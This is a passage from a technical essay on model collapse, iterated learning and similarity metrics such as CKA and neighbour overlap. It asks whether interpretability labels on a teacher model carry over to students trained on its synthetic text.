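The same reasoning applies to the models researchers study now. People write about what interests them and leave out what everyone knows, so they are more likely to mention a black sheep than a white one. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and photographers point them at things they think are worth photographing. An image model and a text model may have similar representations of cars partly because people photograph and describe the same things about cars.

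If models converge on whatever generates their data, today's models may be converging on the human record rather than the world itself. Landau and Keren describe a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis that allows for this. Convergence on the human record would explain why so many features correspond to concepts people can name, but that correspondence would then depend on who writes the training data.

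Defenders of convergence on the world can reply that the human record is still very informative. Millions of authors have different interests and make different mistakes, so combining their texts cancels many of the quirks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that static embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, could predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Language models did better, but where the study could examine their advantage, it lay mostly in choosing the right country or century, not in the finer order within them. This supports both sides, because the text contains real geography and history, but the models seem to recover them largely through associations between words.

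This kind of structure may also survive when the training text comes from a different source. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from the observation that how often two dates or places appear together depends mainly on the distance between them. This is why models arrange the months in a circle, with January between December and February. The study found that such arrangements are very robust to disturbances in the statistics, so a teacher whose output mentioned December far too often should still produce students with a circle of months. The link between exams and good-luck wishes is less robust because it isn't part of a large pattern of pairs that all depend on one quantity.

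Predicting data can also require reasoning that generating it did not. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) with a murder mystery, an example they take from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the name has to reason from the clues to the murderer. In one of their experiments, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the program did no such estimation when it generated the data.

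Finzi and colleagues also object to using the data-processing inequality for synthetic data, because the inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Such a learner would have gained nothing new from those games, but AlphaZero's network learned nearly everything it knew from them.

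This objection is strong for mathematics, code and games, where the rules determine the answers and computation can uncover them. It doesn't hold for the houseplants, because if the plants in a corpus recover at random, no amount of computation on that corpus will show which ones need water.

### When convergence on the teacher would help

The opposing view can also predict good transfer. If researchers have labelled the features of a teacher that learned from human text, and its students converge on it, those labels should largely apply to the students too. Researchers should then compare each student with its teacher instead of with an earlier web-trained model. Work on one popular teacher could apply to many students. For example, GPT-OSS-120B generated much of the synthetic text for K2-Horizon, so the features of GPT-OSS-120B would be a sensible place to start.

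*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that text carries something specific to the model that wrote it. Alemohammad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further on small corpora that different models had written without any prompt. Its own text improved its benchmark scores most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often did harm. At one sampling setting, Qwen2.5-0.5B's own text and Llama's were about equally predictable to it on average, so predictability alone doesn't explain the difference. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that related models are more compatible. However, they measured benchmark scores, not representations, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had already completed its main training.

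There are also reasons a student might not resemble its teacher internally. Cross-entropy rewards a student for matching the teacher's output, not its circuits. The teacher is given an instruction such as "write for a nervous beginner", while the student usually sees only the resulting text and has to infer the instruction, which may require a circuit the teacher doesn't need. The teacher may also represent distinctions that don't show up in its text. In Laubrock's study, the models' activations separated human from machine writing, but when asked directly to tell them apart, the models often did no better than chance, and some ranked the texts backwards. A student trained on those answers would have little chance of learning the distinction.

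### What each view predicts

| Training text | If models converge on the world | If models converge on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher | A capable student matches web-trained models about as well as they match each other, provided the text is accurate and varied. | The student matches its teacher best. More text brings it closer to the teacher, including the teacher's consistent errors. |
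| Several unlike teachers | Separate errors average out, so the match with web-trained models improves. | The student represents the mixture, including which teacher is writing. Errors that the teachers share remain. |
| Checked data | The match improves broadly because the text is more accurate. | The match improves for whatever the checker tests. Elsewhere the student follows the teacher, and it also picks up the checker's errors. |

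The one-teacher case is hard to test with ordinary similarity scores. A teacher trained on human text already resembles other web-trained models, so a student that copied it would resemble them too. A more informative test would train one student on a teacher that keeps a distinction, such as between causes of wilting, and another on a teacher that blurs it, with everything else as similar as possible. If the second student still formed and used the distinction because other passages implied it, that would favour the view that models converge on the world. The opposing view predicts that the distinction would fade as the teacher's text stopped depending on it.

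## The worry that concepts drift over generations of machine-generated text

A student model that picks up its teacher's habits may write training text for the next model, which then picks up the habits of both. Even if each model differs only slightly from its predecessor, the differences could add up until the labels researchers gave to the first model's features no longer fit the last model's.

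Researchers usually call this model collapse, a term that covers several effects with different consequences for interpretability. *Random drift* occurs because a corpus is a finite sample of what its generator could have written, and the next model also learns that sample's chance patterns. *Systematic bias* occurs when sampling settings or a filter push every generation in the same direction. Both can cause *loss of variety*, where the text covers fewer subjects, styles and facts. This mostly removes rare concepts. Systematic bias is the greater danger to interpretability labels from earlier models, because it can change the contexts in which a common phrase appears.

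### Random drift

The simplest model of a lineage uses a bell curve in place of a language model. Draw $n$ numbers from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw $n$ numbers from that one, and so on. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable, sets the new mean to the sample average $\bar{x}$ and the new variance to the average squared distance from it:

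$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - \mu_t)^2 - (\bar{x} - \mu_t)^2.$$

The first term on the right averages $\sigma_t^2$. The second averages $\sigma_t^2/n$, because a sample average misses the true mean by about that much. So each round shrinks the expected variance by a constant factor:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2.$$

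With $n = 100$, the expected variance after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of the original. The mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the starting point equals the expected loss in variance, 63% of the original variance. The final distribution is therefore narrower, and its mean is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it began.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem for the variance formula that divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This formula keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still goes to zero in almost every lineage, while a few lineages with enormous variance keep the average up. The expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that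 this growth comes from drift in the mean, not from the loss of the tails.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe the process as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of each step. If every round uses the same number of samples, the error in the mean keeps growing. If each round uses twice as many as the last, the expected squared error never exceeds twice that of a fit to the real data. They also show that the sample size must grow even faster if the estimation method is biased.

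Language models train on trillions of tokens, so random drift should be slow for common concepts. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus perfectly, and a concept appears in about three documents per corpus. The concept has a 5% chance of missing the next corpus and about a 60% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. Once it vanishes, later models in the lineage cannot recover it. A concept that appears in 3,000 documents has practically no chance of vanishing, and its frequency would typically change by only about 6% over the same ten rounds.

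For this kind of model, the expected number of rounds until only one possible output remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Rare concepts would disappear long before that, leaving researchers with labels that match no feature in the new model. This is inconvenient, but less dangerous than a label that has become wrong without anyone noticing.

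### Bias in sampling and selection

Systematic bias doesn't need small samples. Suppose a teacher has learned to end 70% of its programming exercises with "Good luck!", close to the 73% in the K2 Team's raw text. The developer samples from it at a *temperature* $\tau$ below 1, a setting that makes likely continuations even likelier:

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds that an exercise has the sign-off. If each student learns the resulting frequency exactly and the developer samples from it in the same way, the share of exercises with the sign-off rises from 70% to 84.5%, then 96.7%, then 99.9%. More text would not slow this down, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. At a temperature of 0.9, the share rises more slowly, reaching about 90% after nine rounds. A filter that kept exercises with the sign-off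 twice as often as those without it would also raise the share, from 70% to 95% in three rounds.

In this example, the phrase becomes more common, but its old label becomes less reliable because the phrase increasingly marks the end of an exercise. The ending without the phrase is not rare at first, but it falls from 30% to 0.1% in three rounds at the lower temperature. Bias can therefore also remove concepts that random drift would have preserved.

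### What happened to small language models

The best-known experiments on model collapse used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then prompted it with each 64-token block to generate the next 64 tokens. They trained the next generation on these continuations and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens.) When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance degraded only slightly.

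Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations lost variety, producing more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability. They also made new errors, producing a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced. These errors are probably worse for labels than the loss of variety because they combine concepts in ways that human text doesn't.

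Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. In an earlier version of the OPT experiment, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this was collapse only in the sense that the model produced invented data. Another definition, the blurring of separate kinds of data into one, might matter most to interpretability researchers, because a feature that once distinguished two concepts could then respond to both.

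How the generator chooses its words also makes a large difference. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and outputs the most probable one. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared beam search with other methods on GPT-2 and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on text the previous model had written to continue Wikipedia passages. The table gives scores before and after the nine rounds. A higher diversity score means less repetition within a text, and human text scores 89.

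| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | SmolLM2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29 → 78 | 13 → 89 | 17 → 11 | 7 → 3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 13 → 24 | 88 → 25 | 83 → 24 |
| Sampling without adjustment | 29 → 59 | 13 → 15 | 95 → 99.8 | 91 → 92 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 cut diversity by about 70% in both SmolLM2 and GPT-2, as one would expect if small biases accumulate. Unadjusted sampling did little damage to SmolLM2, but GPT-2's text became extremely varied and hardly resembled human writing. Successive generations of a model can therefore become repetitive or incoherent, and a developer who monitored only diversity would miss the incoherence. Beam search, which developers rarely use for open-ended writing, raised perplexity much more than random sampling did, so the OPT experiments probably made the problem look worse than it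 would be with ordinary sampling.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

The main reply to the worry about collapse is that developers don't delete the human text after each round. In the Gaussian example, suppose each generation adds $n$ new numbers to the existing collection and the next fit uses all of them. To keep the algebra short, assume the variance is known and only the mean needs estimating. By round $t$, the newest batch makes up only $1/t$ of the collection, so its sampling error moves the estimate by only $1/t$ as much. After $T$ rounds,

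$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{\mu}_T - \mu_0)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If each batch replaced the last, the error after $T$ rounds would be $T\sigma^2/n$. After 100 rounds, replacement gives 100 times the error of a fit to the real data, while accumulation gives 1.63 times, even though only 1% of the accumulated data is real. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments (Gerstgrasser and others) and proofs (Kazdan and others; Dey and Donoho) that show the same contrast in more general settings.

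Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions about model collapse rest on unrealistic conditions. Developers train on growing corpora, improve their filters, and keep old human text alongside new synthetic text, so error on ordinary text should not explode. They still consider the loss of rare data a real threat, and say nobody knows how much will disappear or how fast. They also note that the results on accumulating data concern average error, and that researchers had not yet connected other kinds of collapse to the way data accumulate.

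Accumulation also takes more compute, because every model trains on everything written so far. Drayson and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and sampled from several generations of synthetic text as well as human text. Adding the older synthetic text made no significant difference. This finding is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and others, who let the training set grow, but it makes their result less reassuring for a developer with limited compute.

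Accumulation does not stop systematic bias either. In the "Good luck!" example, assume that 0.7 of the human-written exercises have the sign-off and that the developer samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the developer keeps the original human text and adds an equally large synthetic batch each round, the share of exercises with the sign-off reaches 0.86 after three rounds and 0.94 after ten. This is slower than under replacement, where the share reaches 0.999 after three rounds, but it still moves toward 1.

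A constant share of fresh human text limits the drift. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyzes the case of unlimited data and unbiased sampling. If a fraction $\lambda$ of every corpus is synthetic, the gap between the model and the human distribution is multiplied by $\lambda$ each round. Even with 80% synthetic text, only about 11% of an initial gap would remain after ten rounds. A model trained only on its own output would not change. With biased sampling, part of the gap remains. If half of every corpus is human text, the share of exercises with the sign-off settles at about 0.83 instead of 0.7. If only a tenth is human text, it settles at about 0.97.

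With finite samples, even a small supply of outside data changes the long-run result. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that without outside data, the lineage ends up producing a single output, chosen at random. With any steady supply, the average over the lineage's possible long-run states equals the true distribution. But interpretability researchers have to work with particular models, which can still be far from that average.

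### Why studies disagree about safe proportions

Published estimates of how much synthetic text is safe differ by a factor of hundreds. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, using training sets that were 0% to 50% synthetic. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline at up to 20% synthetic data and fell by 8% to 15% beyond 30%. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Dohmatob and others in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from earlier work that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data is not enough, although 10% real data limited the damage in the OPT experiment.

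These studies count different things as harm:

| Source | Setup | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | fine-tuning for one to three rounds on unfiltered examples | lower scores on five tasks |
| Shumailov and colleagues | repeated fine-tuning on beam-search output | higher perplexity on Wikipedia |
| Dohmatob and others, as described in *Context Collapse* | theory of how error falls as data grow | error that stops falling |

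The first and last rows can both be right. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus comes from a teacher that ends 84.5% of exercises with "Good luck!" and the rest comes from people who do so 70% of the time. A model that fits the mixture best would do so 70.01% of the time. No benchmark would detect the difference, and adding more data with the same mixture would not remove it. An error this small matters to someone studying the limits of scaling, but it would hardly change what a feature means.

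In the study by Du and colleagues, synthetic examples replaced original ones in the training sets, so some of the damage may come from having fewer good examples. The training sets also included wrong answers, which may be why mathematical reasoning suffered most, since one wrong step can spoil a whole solution. Models' confidence became less accurate before their answers did, and the 12-billion-parameter model tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as the smallest. But *Context Collapse* reports that in some regimes of the theory, larger models make the problem worse, so size does not reliably protect against it.

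None of these figures can serve as a limit for current pretraining. K2-Horizon's training text was about 45% synthetic, far more than the 20% that Du and colleagues consider safe, but much of the synthetic text came from rephrasing existing documents or from a stronger model. A percentage doesn't show whether the text adds information from outside the model's lineage or only repeats what the model already contains.

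### Filters and models that learn from each other

Developers who can't tell which web pages a machine wrote can try to estimate how likely each page is to be synthetic. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector of machine-written text and used its scores to set how often each document appeared in the next training set. In corpora with equal amounts of human and synthetic text, this prevented the decline they saw without the detector. For both models, it also gave better results than training on the human text alone, which suggests that some of the synthetic text was useful.

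Such a filter selects text that the detector classifies as human-written. This should help preserve style and variety, but a fluent passage with a wrong date might pass as easily as a correct one. Over many generations, the selection itself becomes a bias. Yi and colleagues' earlier finding that a filtered lineage converged on its checker's assumptions would apply here too.

Real lineages also cross, because developers train on text from several companies' models, as they did for Motif 3 and K2-Horizon. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied a group of models that each have some private data, share a public human corpus, and add their output to a common pool. A model can learn something new from another model's text without access to the private data behind it, but the models can also become more alike on the tasks they share.

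How models exchange data may also matter. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) tested networks of four image models that trained on each other's output. Shorter cycles of exchange could reduce the damage if real data were present. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaffelder and Gatt's finding that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many.

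If models become more alike, their features would match better, and researchers could more easily reuse findings among models of the same generation. But the whole generation could be moving away from the older models on which researchers first labelled those features.

### Why a lineage may settle on its own assumptions

Linguists studied chains of learners long before developers trained models on synthetic text. In *iterated learning*, one learner hears sentences, forms a hypothesis about the language, and produces sentences for the next learner. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out the long-run behavior of such a chain when the learners follow Bayes' rule.

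Each learner has a *prior* $P(h)$, the probability it gives to each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. After hearing data $d$, it picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probability $P(h \mid d)$. Suppose the hypotheses of one generation happen to follow the prior. Then the probability that a learner in the next generation picks $h$ is

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\underbrace{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}_{P(d)} = \sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h).$$

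Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Griffiths and Kalish also show that the chain reaches the prior from any starting point if learners can move between all the hypotheses. The first learner's data are only one piece of evidence, while the prior affects every generation.

One of their examples has two languages that agree on half of all objects. Each learner starts by giving the first language a probability of 60%, then hears one description, which is wrong 5% of the time. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, their formulas give the next three learners a 36%, 50% and 56% chance of speaking the first. By the fifth learner the chance is 59%, and the starting language has almost no influence. Giving each learner more data slows this process but doesn't change the probability it settles at.

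Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate a weak preference. In the same example, their chance of speaking the first language settles at about 95%, whether their initial preference for it was 51% or 90%. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual way of training neural networks as a version of this strategy, so it may be the better guide to language models.

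Two separate chains of such learners would speak the same language about 91% of the time, even if they had started with different ones, because they had the same prior. An observer who saw only the latest learners might wrongly conclude that both chains had discovered something about the world. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake with model lineages. If two lineages with similar architectures and training methods have similar features after many rounds, both may represent the world, or neither may have retained much besides what its training method favours. Researchers could test this by starting the lineages from corpora that describe different invented worlds, so that agreement between their late generations could not come from a shared world.

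The prior includes everything other than the current data that makes some hypotheses easier to learn. For a network trained from random weights, this means its architecture and training method. But a model that starts from weights pretrained on human text also has that text in its prior. Drayson and colleagues restarted from the same pretrained model in every round, so their lineages should have tended back toward what that model had learned from human text. In that case, settling on the prior would make old labels more likely to still apply.

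Some evidence suggests that real learners behave as the theory predicts. In an experiment reported by Kalish (2007), chains of people learned a relationship between quantities from one another's answers and converged as expected. Researchers have since used the same procedure to find out what language models assume about quantities and causes. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that this use of the procedure depends on the models sampling from their updated probabilities, and examines cases where they may choose deterministically instead.

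The prior might also favour useful structure. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* found that generations of simple networks trained on generated data could settle on a dataset with reusable parts. Its discussion contrasts this with the degradation in model collapse. If large language models behaved the same way, repeated training might make some concepts tidier. Whether they would is very uncertain, because the networks in the study were linear. A tidier concept could also still be wrong about the world.

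Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that every learner has the same prior and learns only from its predecessor. But developers change their architectures and keep adding human text, and each model learns from vastly more than one description. If the theorem is relevant to current models, it is probably because it describes which way a closed lineage would move, perhaps very slowly, and shows why agreement alone is weak evidence about its cause.

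### From changes in text to changes in concepts

Most studies of model collapse measure a model's text or its errors, which aren't enough to establish what changed inside the model. When the share of exercises ending in "Good luck!" rises from 70% to 99.9%, the good-wishes feature might be unchanged, and only the connection between the end of an exercise and the phrase might be stronger. Or the student model might have stopped using the feature there and begun to treat the phrase as punctuation.

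The same uncertainty applies to the lost diversity in SmolLM2's writing. The model may no longer represent the missing subjects, or it may still represent them when they appear in its input but write about them less often. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by testing later generations of the model on human text that contains the missing concepts. SmolLM2's nearly stable perplexity under unadjusted sampling also doesn't show that its features kept their meanings.

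Any further training alters a model, so a measured change in features would need a comparison. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) provides one by training a second lineage from the same starting model on the same amount of fresh real text.

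## Does the measured convergence survive stricter tests?

A developer checking whether a student model still resembles an older one will probably start with a similarity score. Huh and colleagues' case for convergence also relies on such scores, which rose as models became more capable. In 2026, several groups examined how much of this rise comes from the models and how much from how researchers calculate the scores.

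### Why unrelated networks can look alike

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) can be high between two networks with random weights, even though they have learned nothing and their similarity should be about zero. Random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost equally far from one another. In both networks, a text such as "Get well soon" is therefore close to itself and about equally far from every other text, and this shared pattern raises their CKA.

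Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA between two models after someone has shuffled the texts of one of them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and $r$ is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its representations vary substantially. For 1,024 random vectors, the formula gives about 0.43 if each vector has 768 entries and about 0.80 if each has 4,096. Trained networks' representations usually vary along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but those scores still grew with model size in all four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and texts.

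Searching over layers inflates scores too. Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model give 3,200. The best of 3,200 chance scores is usually higher than the best of 288. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects can make them look more alike, which is also what the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

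### Shuffling the texts to find the chance level

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Run both models on the same $n$ items, compute the similarity for every pair of layers, and keep the highest score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that one model's "get well soon" might line up with the other's "sort this list". Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
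3. Recompute every layer score and again keep the highest. The matches are now wrong, so this score shows what chance and the search over layers can produce together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 200.
5. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the observed one, and take the 191st smallest of the 201 values as the threshold $c$. About 5% of chance scores exceed it.
6. Rescale the observed score:

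$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right).$$

After calibration, a perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. Suppose a small language model scores 0.60 against a vision model, with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.80, with a threshold of 0.70 (all four numbers are invented). The raw score is higher for the larger model, which suggests convergence, but both calibrated scores are 0.33.

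Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | positions of all items after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
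| Neighbour score | which ten items are nearest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that the apparent global convergence came mostly from the models' width and depth, while the convergence of neighbourhoods was real. A version of CKA that emphasises nearby items showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. They therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, or "who is near whom", as Brbić puts it in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026).

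The correlations in the table show whether better models are more alike, but not how alike two particular models are. Someone moving a probe from one model to another needs those two to be similar, and they could be very similar even without that trend.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

How close an item's nearest neighbour is depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be just another car, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption naming the same make of car for a language model, so the two models can have different neighbours even when both are good matches.

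Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection of items being compared. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. With only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but the two models' neighbours are almost all different. Agreement stayed about the same when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to include the nearest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Replacing the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not prevent the decline.

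They also checked whether stronger language models still agree more with vision models. They tested 55 language models and, using only those from the original study, fitted a line relating benchmark score to agreement with vision models. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, this line predicted the newer models' agreement worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found a continuing trend with cleaner captions, so caption quality may explain some of the difference. The two findings are also compatible if agreement is still rising, but more slowly.

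Comparisons within one modality matter more for this question, because human and synthetic text are both text. As the collection grew to a million items, the single-neighbour score between the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, the copies' neighbour scores on the captions hardly changed, while the typical score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

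Koepke and colleagues also tested whether six language models from different families agree on fine distinctions. Within each category of photographs, they checked whether two models ranked the distances between captions in the same order, and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Gemini had written these captions, so this agreement was on synthetic text. On a different set of images, the overall rank correlation for one cross-family pair fell to 0.75 with the original Wikipedia captions, compared with at least 0.92 for language models reading Gemini's descriptions. Clean machine-written text may therefore make two models look more alike than short, noisy human text does, so a researcher should test a successor on both.

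These results are encouraging, but the OpenLLaMA models belong to one family, the Pythia models share a training corpus, and no comparison pairs a model trained on human text with one trained only on synthetic text. The results do show that language models can agree on fine-grained neighbourhoods in a large collection, so it would be fair to hold a student model to that standard.

### The same links with different lengths

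Neighbour scores are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If one trend survives calibration and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues separated these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by using a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they computed the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. They then counted the links that appeared in both models' trees, regardless of their length. After calibration, all 204 vision-language pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

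They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. After rescaling each model's distances, they gave every shared link a weight:

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}\right)^{1/t}.$$

A smaller $t$ is stricter. If a link has length 9 in one model and 10 in the other, it counts as 0.9 at $t = 1$ but only 0.35 at $t = 0.1$. The tree overlap kept 83% of its value at $t = 1$, 35% at $t = 0.1$ and 5.5% at $t = 0.01$. The neighbour score fell almost identically, to 86%, 39% and 6%. The upward trend with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the drop in scores, since a stricter rule is bound to lower them.

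The five invented texts from earlier show why lengths matter for labels. The two models differ only in where they place "good luck", which is at 3 in model A and 7 in model B. In both models, the shortest tree links each text to the next one along the line, so the tree overlap is a perfect 1. With lengths included at $t = 1$, the score drops to 0.63, because the link from "safe travels" to "good luck" is three times as long in model B as in model A, and the link from "good luck" to "sort this list" is a fifth as long.

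### Where the papers disagree

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed ranking these tests by strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every neighbourhood and the spanning tree. The reverse isn't true, so two models can pass a weak test and fail a strong one. Huh and colleagues predict agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion, from a mathematical argument, but their main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker criteria.

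The ranking removes most of the apparent conflict between Gröger and Koepke, whose measurements are compatible. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. Gröger and colleagues call agreement at this scale local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse.

The claim by You and colleagues that convergence extends to global structure is weaker than it first appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance, but the study did not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

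Researchers still disagree about whether global convergence disappears, and Gröger and colleagues' result does not settle the question. Shi and colleagues showed that calibrating the best score across layers can itself remove a trend, because the threshold depends on whichever layers have the highest chance score. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, although this family had only three sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues used only the middle or last layers, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families.

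The neighbour trend can also depend on how the activations are normalised. For the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, changing the normalisation moved the trend's correlation with model size from 0.84 to −0.92, so a single trend in either direction is weak evidence about what a successor will represent.

### What a researcher could reuse

Researchers could use shared neighbours to carry labels from an old model to a new one. Suppose nine of a text's ten nearest neighbours in the old model contain good wishes. If the new model keeps eight of those ten neighbours, at least seven of its ten must contain good wishes, so a majority vote gives the same label. If it keeps only five, as few as four of its ten might contain good wishes, and the vote could change. In the earlier comparison on Wikipedia captions, two language models shared about half of their neighbours, which is too few to guarantee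 the same label, though the vote would often still be right. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of vote, with five neighbours, to measure how well a population of neurons separates categories. But the neighbours don't specify a direction in the new model's activations, so they are not enough to transfer a probe or an SAE dictionary.

Matching neighbours may still be a sign of shared features. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that models agree on which attributes an item has but give those attributes different strengths. Two models might both represent "good luck with the chemistry exam" as a good wish about chemistry and a test, while one emphasises the wish and the other the chemistry. Texts that share many attributes would then be neighbours in both models, even if the distances between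 them differed. In support of this, they found that SAE features usually matched better than the original activations between models of different modalities. Within one modality, the advantage was smaller, and SAE features sometimes matched worse.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed less about rare words. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. If the same relationship holds for synthetic corpora, a word that a generator uses a quarter as often as people do would lose twice as much agreement as it does in human text. The average score could still be high, because common words would still match.

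*Shared linear structure* would be more useful for probes. If a linear map $M$ translates the new model's activations into the old model's, so that $h_{\text{old}} \approx M h_{\text{new}} + c$, then an old probe with direction $w$ can be rewritten for the new model:

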